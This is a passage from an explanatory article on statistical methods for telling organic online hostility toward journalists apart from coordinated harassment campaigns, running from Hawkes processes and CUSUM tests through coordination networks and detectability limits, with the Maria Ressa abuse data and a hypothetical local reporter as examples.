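The software was set to avoid false accusations, so it missed a good deal of abuse. It worked mainly on English and on mixtures of English and Tagalog, and earlier tests suggested that it caught only about half of the abusive messages in English. It also couldn't easily read text inside pictures, and one death threat used an image and contained no abusive words. The study did not cover private messages on Facebook, where Ressa says she received the most brutal abuse. The counts are therefore too low, but they can still show when abuse rose and fell if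 the software missed about the same share throughout.

Abuse rose most sharply after identifiable events. The largest surge on her Facebook page came in October 2016, when Rappler published a three-part investigation of online propaganda networks linked to the Philippine state. The next most intense followed her reporting on an attack at a Manila resort in June 2017. On Twitter the researchers found three large spikes, each with more than 50 highly explicit abusive tweets in a week:

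- In early May 2020, Ressa misspoke in an interview with Australian television, and attackers used the error against her.
- In June 2020, a Manila court convicted her of criminal libel.
- In August 2020, she criticised President Rodrigo Duterte's government over the country's Covid-19 cases.

This pattern fits an organised campaign, since organisers may tell people when to attack. Rappler's executive editor believed that a "troll army" was being commanded to respond to each development. The pattern also fits sincere anger, since Duterte had millions of real supporters who followed the same news and would have been angry on the same days. The accounts' behaviour was stronger evidence of orchestration than the height of the spikes. During nine days around the verdict, for example, more than 40 pro-Duterte accounts each mentioned Ressa over 30 times.

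The verdict also shows that counting every mention of a person can overstate the hostility toward them. Tweets about Ressa peaked on the day of the decision, but the largest group of them expressed shock at the conviction or support for her.

Rappler tried to reduce the abuse on her page with stricter moderation, but attacks dropped only when she posted less, from the second half of 2018. A falling total can therefore mean that the target is posting less, perhaps because the harassment is succeeding, so analysts should track both the total and the rate of attacks per post.

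A baseline reconstructed from old posts can be too low, because abusive accounts get deleted or suspended. In the Ressa data, researchers identified 878 accounts that had posted highly explicit abusive tweets, and 160 of them (about 18%) were gone or suspended by mid-February 2021. Someone who searched Twitter for that abuse only then would probably have missed their posts. If Pell searches for last year's insults today, last year will look calmer than it was, and hostility will seem to have risen this year.

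Even with all this material, ICFJ did not measure how much abuse a comparable Filipino journalist received. That comparison is less important in Ressa's case because of the volume of abuse and the explicit threats, but it would be crucial for somebody who gets three or four rude replies a month.

### Clusters that come from chance

Suppose Pell persuades several reporters on similar papers to keep logs, and they average four incidents a month across all channels. At that rate she would expect 48 incidents in a year, and she had 53 (the 41 replies, nine reviews, two letters and the suspension).

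The simplest null model for such counts is a Poisson process, in which incidents arrive independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is four a month, the probability of exactly k incidents in a month is e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!. Under this model, a yearly total of 53 or more occurs in roughly one year out of four, so Pell's total is unremarkable.

Pell may have focused on a single bad month, though, which is weaker evidence of a change than it seems. With an average of four incidents a month, the probability of nine or more in a given month is about 2.1%. But Pell would have been alarmed by such a month at any point in the year. The chance that all twelve months stay below nine is 0.979 to the twelfth power, or about 77%, so about 23% of reporters with a steady baseline will have at least one month that bad in any given year. The share is higher if they can pick any 30-day stretch instead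 of a calendar month.

Some clusters are too extreme for this explanation. If Pell's history book normally gets a one-star review every five months, the probability of nine in five weeks under the Poisson model is far below one in a billion. That all but rules out nine independent readers posting at the usual rate, but an organised campaign is only one of the other possible explanations. A book club could also produce the cluster, because members who chose and discussed the book together are not independent.

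### When one post provokes another

Real hostility is more clustered than the Poisson model predicts, since people react to each other. A rude reply to Pell appears in front of the writer's followers, one of them adds another, and a third person joins in to defend the second. Statisticians describe this with a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the chance of more. The rate of incidents at time t is:

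λ(t) = μ₀ + Σ α exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the expected rate of incidents at time t.
- μ₀ is the background rate of incidents that no earlier incident provoked.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier incident, and the sum Σ runs over every incident before t.
- α is the amount by which each incident raises the rate immediately afterwards.
- β sets how quickly that effect fades.

The branching ratio, α divided by β, is the average number of further incidents that each incident directly provokes. If it is below one, every burst eventually dies out, and the long-run average rate is μ₀ divided by one minus the branching ratio. If Pell has a background rate of two incidents a month and a branching ratio of 0.5, she'll average four a month, half of them reactions to earlier ones. If α is 0.25 a day and β is 0.5 a day, the rate just after an isolated incident is nearly five times the background rate, and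 half of that increase is gone within a day and a half.

The average is still four a month, but bad months are far more common. If each burst ends in the month it began, about 12% of months now have nine or more incidents, up from 2.1%. About 77% of years contain at least one such month, up from 23%. Most reporters would therefore have a month that looked suspicious in a given year, even though nobody in this example has organised anything.

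The model also separates two ways hostility can rise. An outside push raises the background rate μ₀, for example when a newspaper runs a story about Pell or an organiser tells twenty people to write to her. The α term represents a spreading reaction, in which each hostile post draws in more people. A push that doesn't spread should produce a sudden jump that lasts only as long as the push, while a reaction builds from a few early posts and then dies away.

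In practice, posts prompted by outside events are hard to tell apart from reactions to earlier posts using only the total number of posts over time, as Fujita, Medvedev and colleagues (2018) point out in *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media*. They therefore fitted a variant of the Hawkes model to the exact times of the posts. They tested it on tweets with the hashtag #bitcoin, where they could check its estimates because Twitter's data distinguished original tweets from retweets. They treated original tweets as the outside input and retweets as the spreading reaction. In three sample weeks, the model's estimate of the outside input was close to the actual rate of original tweets, though slightly off in one week. It also correctly attributed the large peaks to retweeting.

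That success depended on a lot of data. The full collection held more than 13 million tweets from under eight months, while Pell has 41 replies from a year. *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* (2020) warns that an analysis can miss an outside influence or a spreading reaction even when its model can describe the process that produced the data.

*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) shows how noisy estimates of a rise can be. In one simulated record, each event during an active phase provoked 1.10 others on average, but three estimates based on how fast the total was growing gave 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32. Sornette's method, which estimates which earlier event probably provoked each new one, can do much better. When he simulated surges that came purely from outside, it misclassified fewer than 1% of them as self-sustaining reactions.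 That result required a realistic assumption about how long an event goes on provoking others, and a wrong assumption could make an outside surge look self-sustaining. In Pell's case, nobody knows whether an insult goes on provoking others for an hour or a fortnight.

A poor estimate of the background rate causes a similar error. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017), a study of trading on a Japanese futures market, found that an overly smooth background led the model to overestimate how much events were provoking one another. If the council announces a controversial housing plan in June and several residents separately write to Pell that week, a model with a constant background will wrongly attribute some of their messages to residents provoking one another.

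Even correctly distinguishing an outside push from a spreading reaction wouldn't settle whether anyone organised the hostility. An outside push could be a television report or an organiser's instruction. A spreading reaction may be entirely organic, or an organiser may have written the first post and left real people to spread the hostility. An organiser can also imitate spreading, as eBay's security staff did when they used three accounts to stage a conversation about Ina Steiner. The model would count the second and third accounts as people reacting to the first.

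### Adding up small excesses

A slow campaign may never produce a month that stands out. If it adds two incidents a month to a baseline of four, most months will have between four and eight, and a reporter with no campaign against her will also have many months in that range. The sign of a campaign is that the excess persists. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to detect a machine slipping out of adjustment, adds up these small excesses until the total is large enough to be convincing.

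For Pell it would work as follows:

1. Choose the baseline rate, here four a month, and the raised rate worth detecting, here six.
2. At the end of each month, score the count by how much better the raised rate explains it. A count of x is (6/4)ˣ × e⁻² times as probable at six a month as at four. The logarithm of that is 0.405x − 2, so every incident adds 0.405 points and every month costs two.
3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
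4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 4.61, the natural logarithm of 100. The counts since the last reset are then at least 100 times as probable at the raised rate as at the baseline.

The reset in step three prevents a long quiet spell from building up a deficit that a later rise would have to work off. It also gives a rough estimate of when the rise began, namely just after the last zero. Here are nine invented months:

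| Month | Incidents | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 6 | +0.43 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 8 | +1.24 | 2.51 |
| 7 | 5 | +0.03 | 2.54 |
| 8 | 8 | +1.24 | 3.79 |
| 9 | 7 | +0.84 | 4.62 |

The alarm goes off in month nine and dates the start of the rise to month four. No month reached nine incidents, so a rule that flagged only very bad months would have missed the rise. A rule that compared each month with the one before would also have missed it, because the count never rose by more than three at a time.

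How long Pell would have to wait depends mostly on how much the campaign adds. When incidents really do arrive at the raised rate r, and the baseline is four, the total gains r × ln(r/4) − (r − 4) points in an average month. Dividing 4.61 by that gain gives the approximate waiting time:

| Incidents the campaign adds each month | Average gain per month | Months to reach 100-to-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.18 | 0.9 |
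| 2 | 0.43 | about 11 |
| 1 | 0.12 | about 40 |

A small campaign takes almost four times as long to detect if its rate of incidents is halved. At one extra incident a month, Pell would wait more than three years and receive about 40 hostile messages from the organiser before the evidence reached 100-to-1.

These figures assume that the analyst guessed the size of the campaign correctly. If she sets the test to look for eight extra incidents and the campaign adds two, the total will drift downward in an average month and the alarm may never sound. The opposite mistake is much less serious. A test set to look for one extra incident would still catch a campaign that adds eight, in a little under three months. Someone worried about a slow campaign should therefore set the test for a small rise and accept that it will take somewhat longer to detect a large one.

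The odds that Pell is the target of a campaign also depend on how common campaigns are, so evidence of 100 to 1 doesn't mean those odds are 100 to 1. If the baseline is right and incidents are independent, false alarms for any one person will come at least 100 months apart on average, but a union that monitored 1,000 reporters might still average up to ten a month.

### What makes the wait longer

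Incidents are not independent, which lengthens the waiting times. With a branching ratio of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the variance of monthly counts is about four times what a Poisson process allows. An analyst who works from monthly counts therefore needs roughly four times as many months to reach the same strength of evidence, so the 11-month wait becomes about three and a half years. If she ignores the clustering and keeps the ordinary threshold, she will get her alarm sooner, but many of her alarms will come from arguments that escalated.

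The baseline can also move. Hiller's 13 rounds of surveys of American local officials show that hostility has stayed high since 2022, and the project's incident records show spikes around high-profile events. Princeton SPIA (2026) reports that threats against officials and politicians often increase in election years. Suppose an election raises the normal rate for planning reporters from four incidents a month to five. Pell's average monthly score then rises from −0.38 to slightly above zero, so her total will eventually reach the threshold even without a campaign. The test can't distinguish that election from an organiser who adds one incident a month.

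The best protection is to keep tracking the comparison group and use its average for each month as the baseline. If hostility rises for everyone who covers planning, Pell's baseline rises with it. The group's counts also fluctuate by chance, so detecting a rise takes longer still, by about a fifth with five comparison reporters. That delay is modest, and without the group she would have no good way to tell whether a rise came from an election or from someone organising attacks on her.

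A test that raises no alarm doesn't clear anyone of suspicion. Pell may have started posting less, as Ressa did, which could keep the count down. The organiser may add too few incidents to show up in a year of counts, or may do harm that produces few incidents to count, as the Stasi did when it left Siegfried Reiprich out of its arrests.

If the alarm sounds and the comparison reporters have seen no similar rise, something has probably changed for Pell in particular. She may have published a story in month four that cost a lot of people money, or a neighbourhood group may have turned against her. She should check whether the extra incidents refer to that story and whether they fade as interest in it does. But a grudge can outlast a news story, and the monthly totals would be the same whether 34 residents sent the replies or one retired builder sent them all.

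## Finding accounts that act together

To find out whether one person is behind the hostile replies to Joan Pell, an analyst has to compare the accounts that sent them. Two strangers who dislike Pell may well both insult her, but they are much less likely to share the same obscure links, repeat the same odd sentences and become active within minutes of each other, week after week.

Researchers usually look for this kind of overlap with a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose actions are unusually similar or close in time. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) set out the general framework, which later studies still use. Earlier methods each looked for one kind of overlap, such as shared links or synchronised posts. The framework treats several of these methods as special cases of one procedure. It assumes that genuine users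 act somewhat independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination.

Accounts that look innocent individually can look suspicious as a group. One username change is unremarkable, but Pacheco and colleagues found 23 Twitter accounts that took the same username within five days in March 2017. That username had been in the news in 2015 for an offensive tweet about President Obama, and the researchers suspected that somebody was trying to keep the persona alive and avoid suspension. Software that scores one account at a time for signs of automation could easily miss this pattern.

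### From shared links to groups

The analyst first guesses how the accounts might be coordinating, then picks a modality to match. A modality is a type of action that accounts can have in common, such as sharing the same link, using the same hashtag or replying to the same account. If Pell's analyst suspects that somebody is giving the hostile accounts material to post, shared links would be a sensible choice.

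She has to look at what the 34 accounts did on the platform besides replying to Pell. They are all on the list because of those replies, so finding that they have them in common would prove nothing.

Next she describes each account by its actions. Here are invented figures for three of the hostile accounts over a year. The fifth column shows how many of 1,000 local accounts shared each page at least once.

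| Page | A | B | C | Local accounts that shared it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council's planning page | 4 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.69 |
| The newspaper's home page | 2 | 0 | 2 | 200 | 1.61 |
| A blog post accusing Pell of taking bribes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5.30 |

Half the local accounts share the council's page, so it means little that A and C are the most alike by raw count. Analysts correct for popularity with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies each count by a weight that is higher for rarer items. A common weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the item. The council's page gets a weight of ln(1,000/500), or 0.69, and the blog post gets ln(1,000/5), or 5.30.

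The analyst then compares each pair of accounts by cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two accounts' weighted counts for page i. The result runs from 0, for accounts with no pages in common, to 1, for accounts that share the same pages in the same proportions. The division stops accounts from looking similar to everybody because they post a lot. A's weighted counts are 2.77, 3.22 and 5.30, and B's are 0.69, 0 and 10.60. The numerator is 58.1 and the denominator is 72.1, so the similarity is 0.81.

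| Pair | Similarity from raw counts | Similarity after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| A and C | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| B and C | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The weighting makes A and B the closest pair instead of A and C. That result may be right, but it depends almost entirely on three shares of one blog post, which both account holders might have found in the same neighbourhood group.

The problem is worse for accounts that do very little. Two accounts that have each shared only one link get the maximum similarity score of 1 if the link is the same. Analysts therefore usually leave out inactive accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4.5 million tweets about the 2023 war, kept only accounts that had used at least five different items, and only items that at least five accounts had used. Rules like these suit the detection of large political campaigns,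 but they would discard a link that only three fake accounts had shared, and they could exclude most of the accounts in a slow campaign. But an organiser who wants fake accounts to look normal has to give them other things to do, as the officers in the 912 group allegedly did, and that filler activity may contain overlaps that the attacks themselves don't.

Most accounts have a little in common with many others, so the analyst keeps only the strongest links. Elmas and colleagues kept roughly one link in 100,000. They then treated each set of accounts that were still connected, directly or through other accounts, as a group. This left 11 groups with at least six members each, about 540 accounts in all. Other researchers use community-detection algorithms to find sets of accounts with many links to each other and few to outsiders.

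A rule that keeps a fixed share of the links will keep some even if nobody in Pell's town is coordinating. Some pairs of accounts would still be more alike than the rest, and the strongest links might form groups. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person read what each suspicious group posted, to check the result and judge whether the group is malicious.

### Choosing a time window

The example with three accounts leaves out timing. Account A might have shared the blog post in March and B in October, and they would look as similar as if they had shared it in the same minute. Many methods therefore count matching actions only when they occur within a set time of each other.

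There is no agreed length for the time window. Panayiotou and colleagues report that earlier studies used anything from one second to several days, and complain that analysts often treat the window as a technical detail. Its length strongly affects how many coincidences to expect by chance. Suppose each of the 34 accounts shares the council's planning page ten times in a 30-day month, at random moments and independently of the others. The accounts form 561 possible pairs. A ten-minute window would produce about 26 coincidences by chance, while a one-day window would produce about 3,700, an average of six or seven per pair.

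Suppose that one person runs two of these accounts and uses them together three more times that month. With a ten-minute window, three coincidences would be very unusual for a single pair, but with a one-day window, three more would hardly be noticeable. If the operator waits a few hours before switching accounts, however, the ten-minute window will miss all three. Panayiotou and colleagues measured this trade-off in tests on 14 real campaigns. Real residents keep similar hours and follow the same news, so their activity would coincide by chance even more often than this arithmetic suggests.

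The way an analyst divides up time also affects which posts count as coinciding. If she cuts each day into separate hours, posts at 8:59 and 9:01 fall into different windows and don't count as a coincidence, but posts at 9:01 and 9:59 do. Overlapping windows, each starting a few minutes after the last, solve this problem but require more computation.

When nobody knows how a campaign operates, it makes sense to try several time windows and check whether the same accounts keep appearing together. A group deserves much less trust if it appears with only one window and the analyst chose that window after seeing the results.

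### Combining timing with several kinds of action

Another option is to do without a sharp cut-off. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, let a coincidence lose value gradually as the gap between the two actions grows. (Three of them also wrote *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*.) Whenever two accounts act on the same item, the link between them gains this much weight:

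e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

- Δt is the time between the two actions.
- β sets how quickly a coincidence loses value.
- n is the number of accounts that used the item, so popular items count for little.

If β makes the value halve every day, two accounts that use the same hashtag an hour apart get 97% of the full value, and two that use it a week apart get less than 1%. Slow campaigns are a problem even with slower decay, because if the value halved only once a month, two actions six months apart would still keep less than 2% of it.

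The researchers build a separate layer of the network for each modality, each with its own β, and then search for groups across all the layers at once. They keep the layers apart partly because an organiser could otherwise hide a real overlap by having the accounts like and follow strangers at random. To choose β, they try different values and keep the one that divides the layer most cleanly into groups. This doesn't require a list of known campaign accounts, but groups of friends can also produce a clean division.

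They compared 20 methods and variants on 26 datasets from influence campaigns whose accounts were already known. One of their measures gives higher scores to methods that find large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts. On that measure, the combined method had the best average rank, 3.12. A simpler method, which looked only for accounts that mentioned the same people at about the same time, was close behind at 3.38. Averaged over all six measures, the simpler method came first and the combined one second. This is mildly encouraging for cases like Pell's, since accounts that attack a person often mention that person, but an analyst would still have to look at whom else they mention.

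The main advantage of the combined method is that the analyst doesn't need to know in advance which modality will reveal the group. Methods limited to one modality sometimes failed completely when a campaign didn't use it. However, combining layers tended to split a campaign into separate groups, so the best group contained few innocent accounts but missed many that took part.

Analysts also have to decide in how many modalities two accounts must coincide to count as coordinated. The loosest rule accepts a coincidence in any one modality, and the strictest requires one in every modality. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* that the strictest rule may leave only a few very tightly coordinated accounts. In the war study, Elmas and colleagues examined five modalities and found no pair of accounts with a strong link in more than one, so they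 would have found none of their 11 groups if they had required two.

### Replies that gather under one post

All of these methods look for accounts that resemble one another, whatever the accounts are doing. *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* (Pote, Elmas and colleagues, 2025) looks specifically at accounts that crowd into the replies under one person's post. To see which replies came from an influence operation, the researchers used 43 datasets that Twitter had published on state-backed operations whose accounts it had suspended. They defined a coordinated reply attack as five or more direct replies to one post from these accounts.

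The definition doesn't require hostility. The operation with the most targets supported President Aleksandar Vučić of Serbia, and its accounts wrote friendly replies as well as derisive ones. Still, the targets included many people one would expect to be harassed. The researchers identified 102 journalists among the Serbian operation's targets, the largest category.

The threshold of five replies also misses nearly all of a slow campaign. Operation accounts replied to about 15.3 million posts, but only 96,041 of them (0.6%) received five or more such replies. Many of the replies to the other posts may have been harmless chatter, but an organiser who sent Pell one insult under each of her posts would never reach the threshold, however long the campaign lasted.

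Pote and colleagues trained two machine-learning models. The first is meant to recognise attacked posts. Most of its 99 features summarise the replies under a post: their numbers of likes, reposts, links and hashtags, how soon they arrived and how similar their wording was. For comparison, the researchers collected posts that the same people made after the last known reply by an operation account. This was a good choice, because a model trained on attacked journalists and random users might have learned only to recognise journalists.

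The second model is designed to identify the attacking accounts among everyone who replied to an attacked post. It uses 76 features, including the account's age. The most useful feature was how closely an account's replies resemble other people's replies to the same post. The attacking accounts had a median age of about four months, compared with two years for ordinary accounts.

The first model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88, and the second had an AUC of 0.97. For the first model, AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked post a higher score than a randomly chosen post from the comparison group. For the second, it is the probability that a randomly chosen attacking account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

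The AUC of 0.97 (1 is perfect) came from a test with equal numbers of attacking and ordinary accounts. In the full data, fewer than 1% of the accounts that replied belonged to an operation. When the researchers tested a version of the model on data with that imbalance, the AUC was still 0.96, but 30% of the accounts the model flagged were ordinary users, and it missed 28% of the attackers.

The model for detecting attacked posts also did poorly on operations it hadn't seen in training. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that were attacked with the share of attacked posts the model flagged. A model trained on the Serbian operation scored 0.85 on that operation but only 0.52 to 0.65 on others. Since half the posts in these tests were attacked, flagging every post would have scored 0.67. The model for detecting attacking accounts usually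 did better on unseen operations. After training on a Turkish operation, for example, it scored at least 0.84 on all the others.

These results make the second model more promising for Pell than the first. An analyst could compare the wording of her hostile replies even if they arrived under different posts, though the model hasn't been tested on such replies. All the training examples came from operations that Twitter caught, which may have been cruder than those it missed.

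### Attackers who behave alike

Wang and colleagues studied attacks on 13 women journalists and reached a stronger conclusion about coordination than their evidence supports. They collected about three million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and arranged each conversation as a reply tree, with the journalist's post at the root and each reply branching from the tweet it answers. A reply's meaning can depend on its position in the tree. "You're an idiot" is an attack on the journalist if it answers her post, but it may be a defence of her if it answers someone who has just insulted her.

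Two people labelled a sample of replies as coming from attackers, supporters or bystanders. Attackers were mostly people who wrote toxic replies to the journalist or insulted her personally. Supporters agreed with her without being toxic. Nearly everyone else was a bystander, including people who were abusing each other. The labellers agreed on only 70% of replies at first, and reached full agreement after discussing their differences and refining the criteria. A model that used both the content and the position of each reply then classified 82% of the labelled replies correctly. Without position, its accuracy fell to 74%.

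Sorting replies in this way doesn't show who is working together, so the researchers examined whether people preferred to answer others with similar interests, stay on similar topics and reply quickly. Attackers showed clear preferences, while supporters didn't. The researchers describe the attackers as clearly coordinated, but concede that they have no direct evidence of joint planning and call what they found "implicit coordination".

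An undirected pile-on would produce much the same pattern, because people who are angry with a journalist for the same reason tend to care about the same topics and follow the same accounts. Supporters are a weak comparison group, since a journalist's friends, colleagues and readers may be more varied than her enemies. Hostile critics whom nobody had organised would be a better one, but the study has no such group. The study is also partly circular, because the labellers considered a reply's topic when deciding whether some people were attackers, and the researchers then measured how attackers chose topics. The study therefore shows that attackers behaved alike, but doesn't establish that they coordinated.

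Better evidence comes from a strange sentence that two accounts posted about thirteen hours apart on December 9, 2022: "The golden master behind you has begun to have trouble again". Two people are unlikely to have written that independently. The researchers accept that one account might have copied the other, but the match at least suggests a connection that a shared dislike of the journalist wouldn't explain.

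The study also links attacks to journalists posting less often. When attackers wrote more than 80% of the replies to a post, the journalist typically waited about a day longer before posting again. However, one passage in the paper describes the wait after heavily attacked posts as slightly shorter, which contradicts the rest of the paper. The 80% rule also ignores the number of replies, so a post with a single reply would count as heavily attacked if an attacker wrote it. And journalists might have paused for other reasons, such as their editors' schedules or political events.

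The median wait before a target's next post was about 46 hours, both after posts with no attackers and after posts where attackers wrote fewer than 20% of the replies. Thinly spread hostility may still wear a person down over a year, but it didn't visibly slow the next post in this data, so a target's posting habits are unlikely to reveal a slow campaign.

### Comparing suspects with ordinary accounts

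Wang and colleagues needed a better comparison group, and research on coordination between states shows how much a comparison group can change a result. Earlier researchers studied how accounts run by different governments interacted on Twitter, and reported that thirteen states were deliberately working together. They had no ordinary accounts for comparison, so they couldn't tell how often such interactions happen without deliberate coordination.

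In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) used data on 26 operations from 16 countries. They added control accounts, which were ordinary accounts that had posted on the same topics over the same period. They tested whether accounts run by two governments were more alike, or interacted more, than the control accounts for the same two states. The tests included comparisons of replies, reposts, shared links, shared hashtags and similar wording.

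None of the 197 tests showed a statistically significant excess, and the government accounts scored higher than the controls in only nine. For example, the tests comparing connections between accounts from an Egyptian and Emirati operation and Qatari accounts gave p-values of 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, although the totals had made these accounts seem closely connected. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed almost half the time.

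This doesn't prove that states never cooperate. Some of the operations were very small, with only 11 accounts from Bangladesh and 29 from Qatar, so a modest amount of cooperation could have gone unnoticed. The control accounts belonged to people who used certain hashtags, and Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that this may have captured conversations that were too broad or too narrow. The study doesn't cast doubt on coordination within each operation, but it removes most of the reason to believe that the operations coordinated with each other, because ordinary people interested in the same events produced similar patterns.

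Pell's analyst could make the same kind of comparison. She would calculate the average similarity among the 34 hostile accounts, leaving out anything they posted to or about Pell. Then she would draw 34 accounts at random from a pool of control accounts, calculate their average similarity, and repeat this a thousand times. If only ten of the random groups had an average similarity as high as the hostile group's, such similarity would be rare among the controls.

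The meaning of that result depends on whom she chose as controls. If they were ordinary local accounts, the hostile accounts would probably look more similar to one another just because people who hate Pell's articles about housing share opinions. Better controls would be people who are angry about the same housing estates but have never replied to Pell, or people who send rude replies to another reporter on the same subject. They should have posted in the same months as the hostile accounts and about as often. A shared opinion would then raise the similarity among both the controls and the hostile accounts, and any remaining difference would be harder to explain without some connection between the hostile accounts.

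### Fans, activists and colleagues

Even a real connection may be innocent. Of the 11 groups that Elmas and colleagues found in the tweets about the war, only three accounted for the widely shared misleading claims. The others mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. In one group, every account had posted the same statement that civilians always suffer most in war, with a call for American lawmakers to press for restraint. The text came from a public campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation.

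The accounts in that group had written almost nothing else of their own but reposted a great deal, so the researchers suspected that automated accounts might have joined in, though they didn't confirm it. People who often repost but rarely write their own posts would look much the same if they agreed to a request from a group they support. Pote and colleagues similarly warn that activists who organise among themselves may use reply attacks, so they advise against labelling anyone as part of an influence operation until a human has checked thoroughly.

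If the analyst ran the standard method on every account in Pell's town, Pell's own newsroom might well be one of the first groups to emerge. Its reporters share the same new articles within minutes, quote the same headlines and reply to the same councillors, mostly during office hours. The residents' association might come next, followed by fans of the local football club. The people in each group are connected, and the reporters even take instructions from an employer, but that doesn't mean any of them are attacking anyone.

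If twelve of Pell's 34 hostile accounts are grouped together, the analyst should read their posts and consider what else could connect them. Membership of the same neighbourhood group would explain a shared grudge, a shared blog post and even some shared phrases. It would less easily explain why all twelve usually go quiet in the same weeks, which might happen if one retired builder who often goes on holiday ran them all.

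## How small and quiet a group can be before it cannot be found

Pell's analyst can always find some group among the 34 hostile accounts, so she needs to know how many accounts must coordinate, and how closely, for her to tell a real group from an accidental one. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues answer this using earlier statistical work on detecting a small block of slightly raised numbers in a large table of random ones.

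### Scoring each pair of accounts

The table has a row and a column for every account, and each cell holds the score of one pair. To calculate a score, the researchers take every item that both accounts acted on, such as a link they both shared or a person they both replied to. They measure the average time between one account's action and the other's next one, so they don't have to choose a time window. Then they randomise the times 100 times under a null model and count how often the randomised gap is at least as short as the real one. If that happens r times, the p-value for the item is (r + 1)/101. A pair with several items in common gets one combined p-value, p, and the score is:

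Y = −ln(p) − 1

Independent accounts score zero on average, and a p-value of 0.05 gives a score of about 2. One shared item can contribute at most 3.6, because the p-value can't fall below 1/101. A pair with no items in common scores zero.

This test can use the replies to Pell themselves, because it takes the shared target as given and examines only the timing. But most of the 34 accounts replied to her only once, so there would be very little timing data for each pair.

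Suppose k of the n accounts coordinate. The signal strength, μ, is the average score of the pairs inside that group. Under the distribution the researchers assume, 5% of pairs have a p-value below 0.05 when μ is zero. The share rises to about 10% when μ is 0.28, 13% when it is 0.47 and 37% when it is 2. A group can therefore coordinate while most of its pairs show no statistically significant sign of it.

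### Four definitions of chance

The scores depend heavily on the null model. The researchers tried four on 26 influence operations whose accounts Twitter had already identified. The last two columns show the signal they measured when operation accounts replied to the same person:

| Null model | Timing that counts as chance | Mean μ | Highest μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | The period in which anyone in the data performed that type of action | 1.64 | 6.02 |
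| Uniform-account | The period in which each account was active | 0.99 | 2.95 |
| Account-activity | The date of each action, and the hours each account usually keeps | 0.062 | 0.55 |
| Item-virality | The times at which all accounts acted on the same item | −0.012 | 0.56 |

The two uniform models produce the strongest signals partly because they don't account for daily routines. Residents of one town sleep at the same hours, so their posts are closer together than they would be at random times, and these models count that as synchrony. Ordinary accounts got positive average scores in almost every test of the uniform models, although a sound null model would have given them an average of zero.

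The account-activity model allows for daily habits but not for news. If two residents share a council announcement as soon as it appears, they will look more synchronised than they are. The item-virality model corrects for this, but it fails on rare items. When only two accounts have shared a blog post, once each, the model can draw times only from those two moments, so the randomised gap is never longer than the real one and the p-value is always 1. This is a serious weakness for a case like Pell's, because a link that only a few accounts shared was the best clue in the earlier example of accounts A, B and C. None of the four models allows for both daily habits and popular items.

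The account-activity model has another drawback for detecting slow campaigns. It keeps the date of every action and redraws only the hour, so if an organiser uses one account on Monday and the next on Tuesday, the model treats the one-day gap as chance. It also wouldn't give any weight to twelve accounts going quiet in the same weeks, so Pell's analyst would have to test that separately.

A stricter definition of chance makes ordinary accounts look more independent, as they should, but it also makes more of the real coordination look like chance. The researchers don't claim to have found the right compromise.

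### Impossible, hard and easy

Two boundaries divide the possible values of μ into three regimes. Detection is impossible below the first boundary:

μ_IT = min{√(2 ln(n/k)/(k−1)), √2·n/k²}

It is easy at or above the second:

μ_comp = min{√n/(k−1), √(2n(n−1))/(k(k−1))}

Between the two, it is hard.

"Impossible" means that, for any test, the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 0.34. Guessing gives a total of 1, so a test might still do better than guessing, but not well enough to rely on.

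In the easy regime, at least one of two quick tests can detect the group. The sum test checks whether the total of all the scores is too high. The spectral test checks the table's largest eigenvalue, which grows when a single block of raised scores dominates the table.

In the hard regime, the data may contain enough information, but the only known way to use it is to check every possible group. No computer could do this for 50 accounts among 10,000, because there are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose them. Even an exhaustive search is guaranteed to work only when μ exceeds 2√(ln(n/k)/(k−1)), which is about 0.66 in this example. That is 41% above the first boundary, and nobody has proved whether any test would succeed between these two values.

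The claim that no quick method exists rests on an unproved assumption about a puzzle called planted clique. Someone builds a random network of n people by tossing a coin to decide whether to link each pair, then secretly adds links so that k of the people are all connected to one another. Under the planted clique conjecture, no algorithm with a practical running time can tell the altered network from an untouched one if k is well below √n. *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (2013) connected this puzzle to the problem of finding a block of raised values in a table. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel extended the connection to many kinds of scores in *Universality of Computational Lower Bounds for Submatrix Detection* (2019). Decades of failed attempts to disprove the conjecture support it. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues report in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*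 (2026) that no known efficient algorithm beats the √n limit, and they trust the conjecture enough to base an encryption scheme partly on it.

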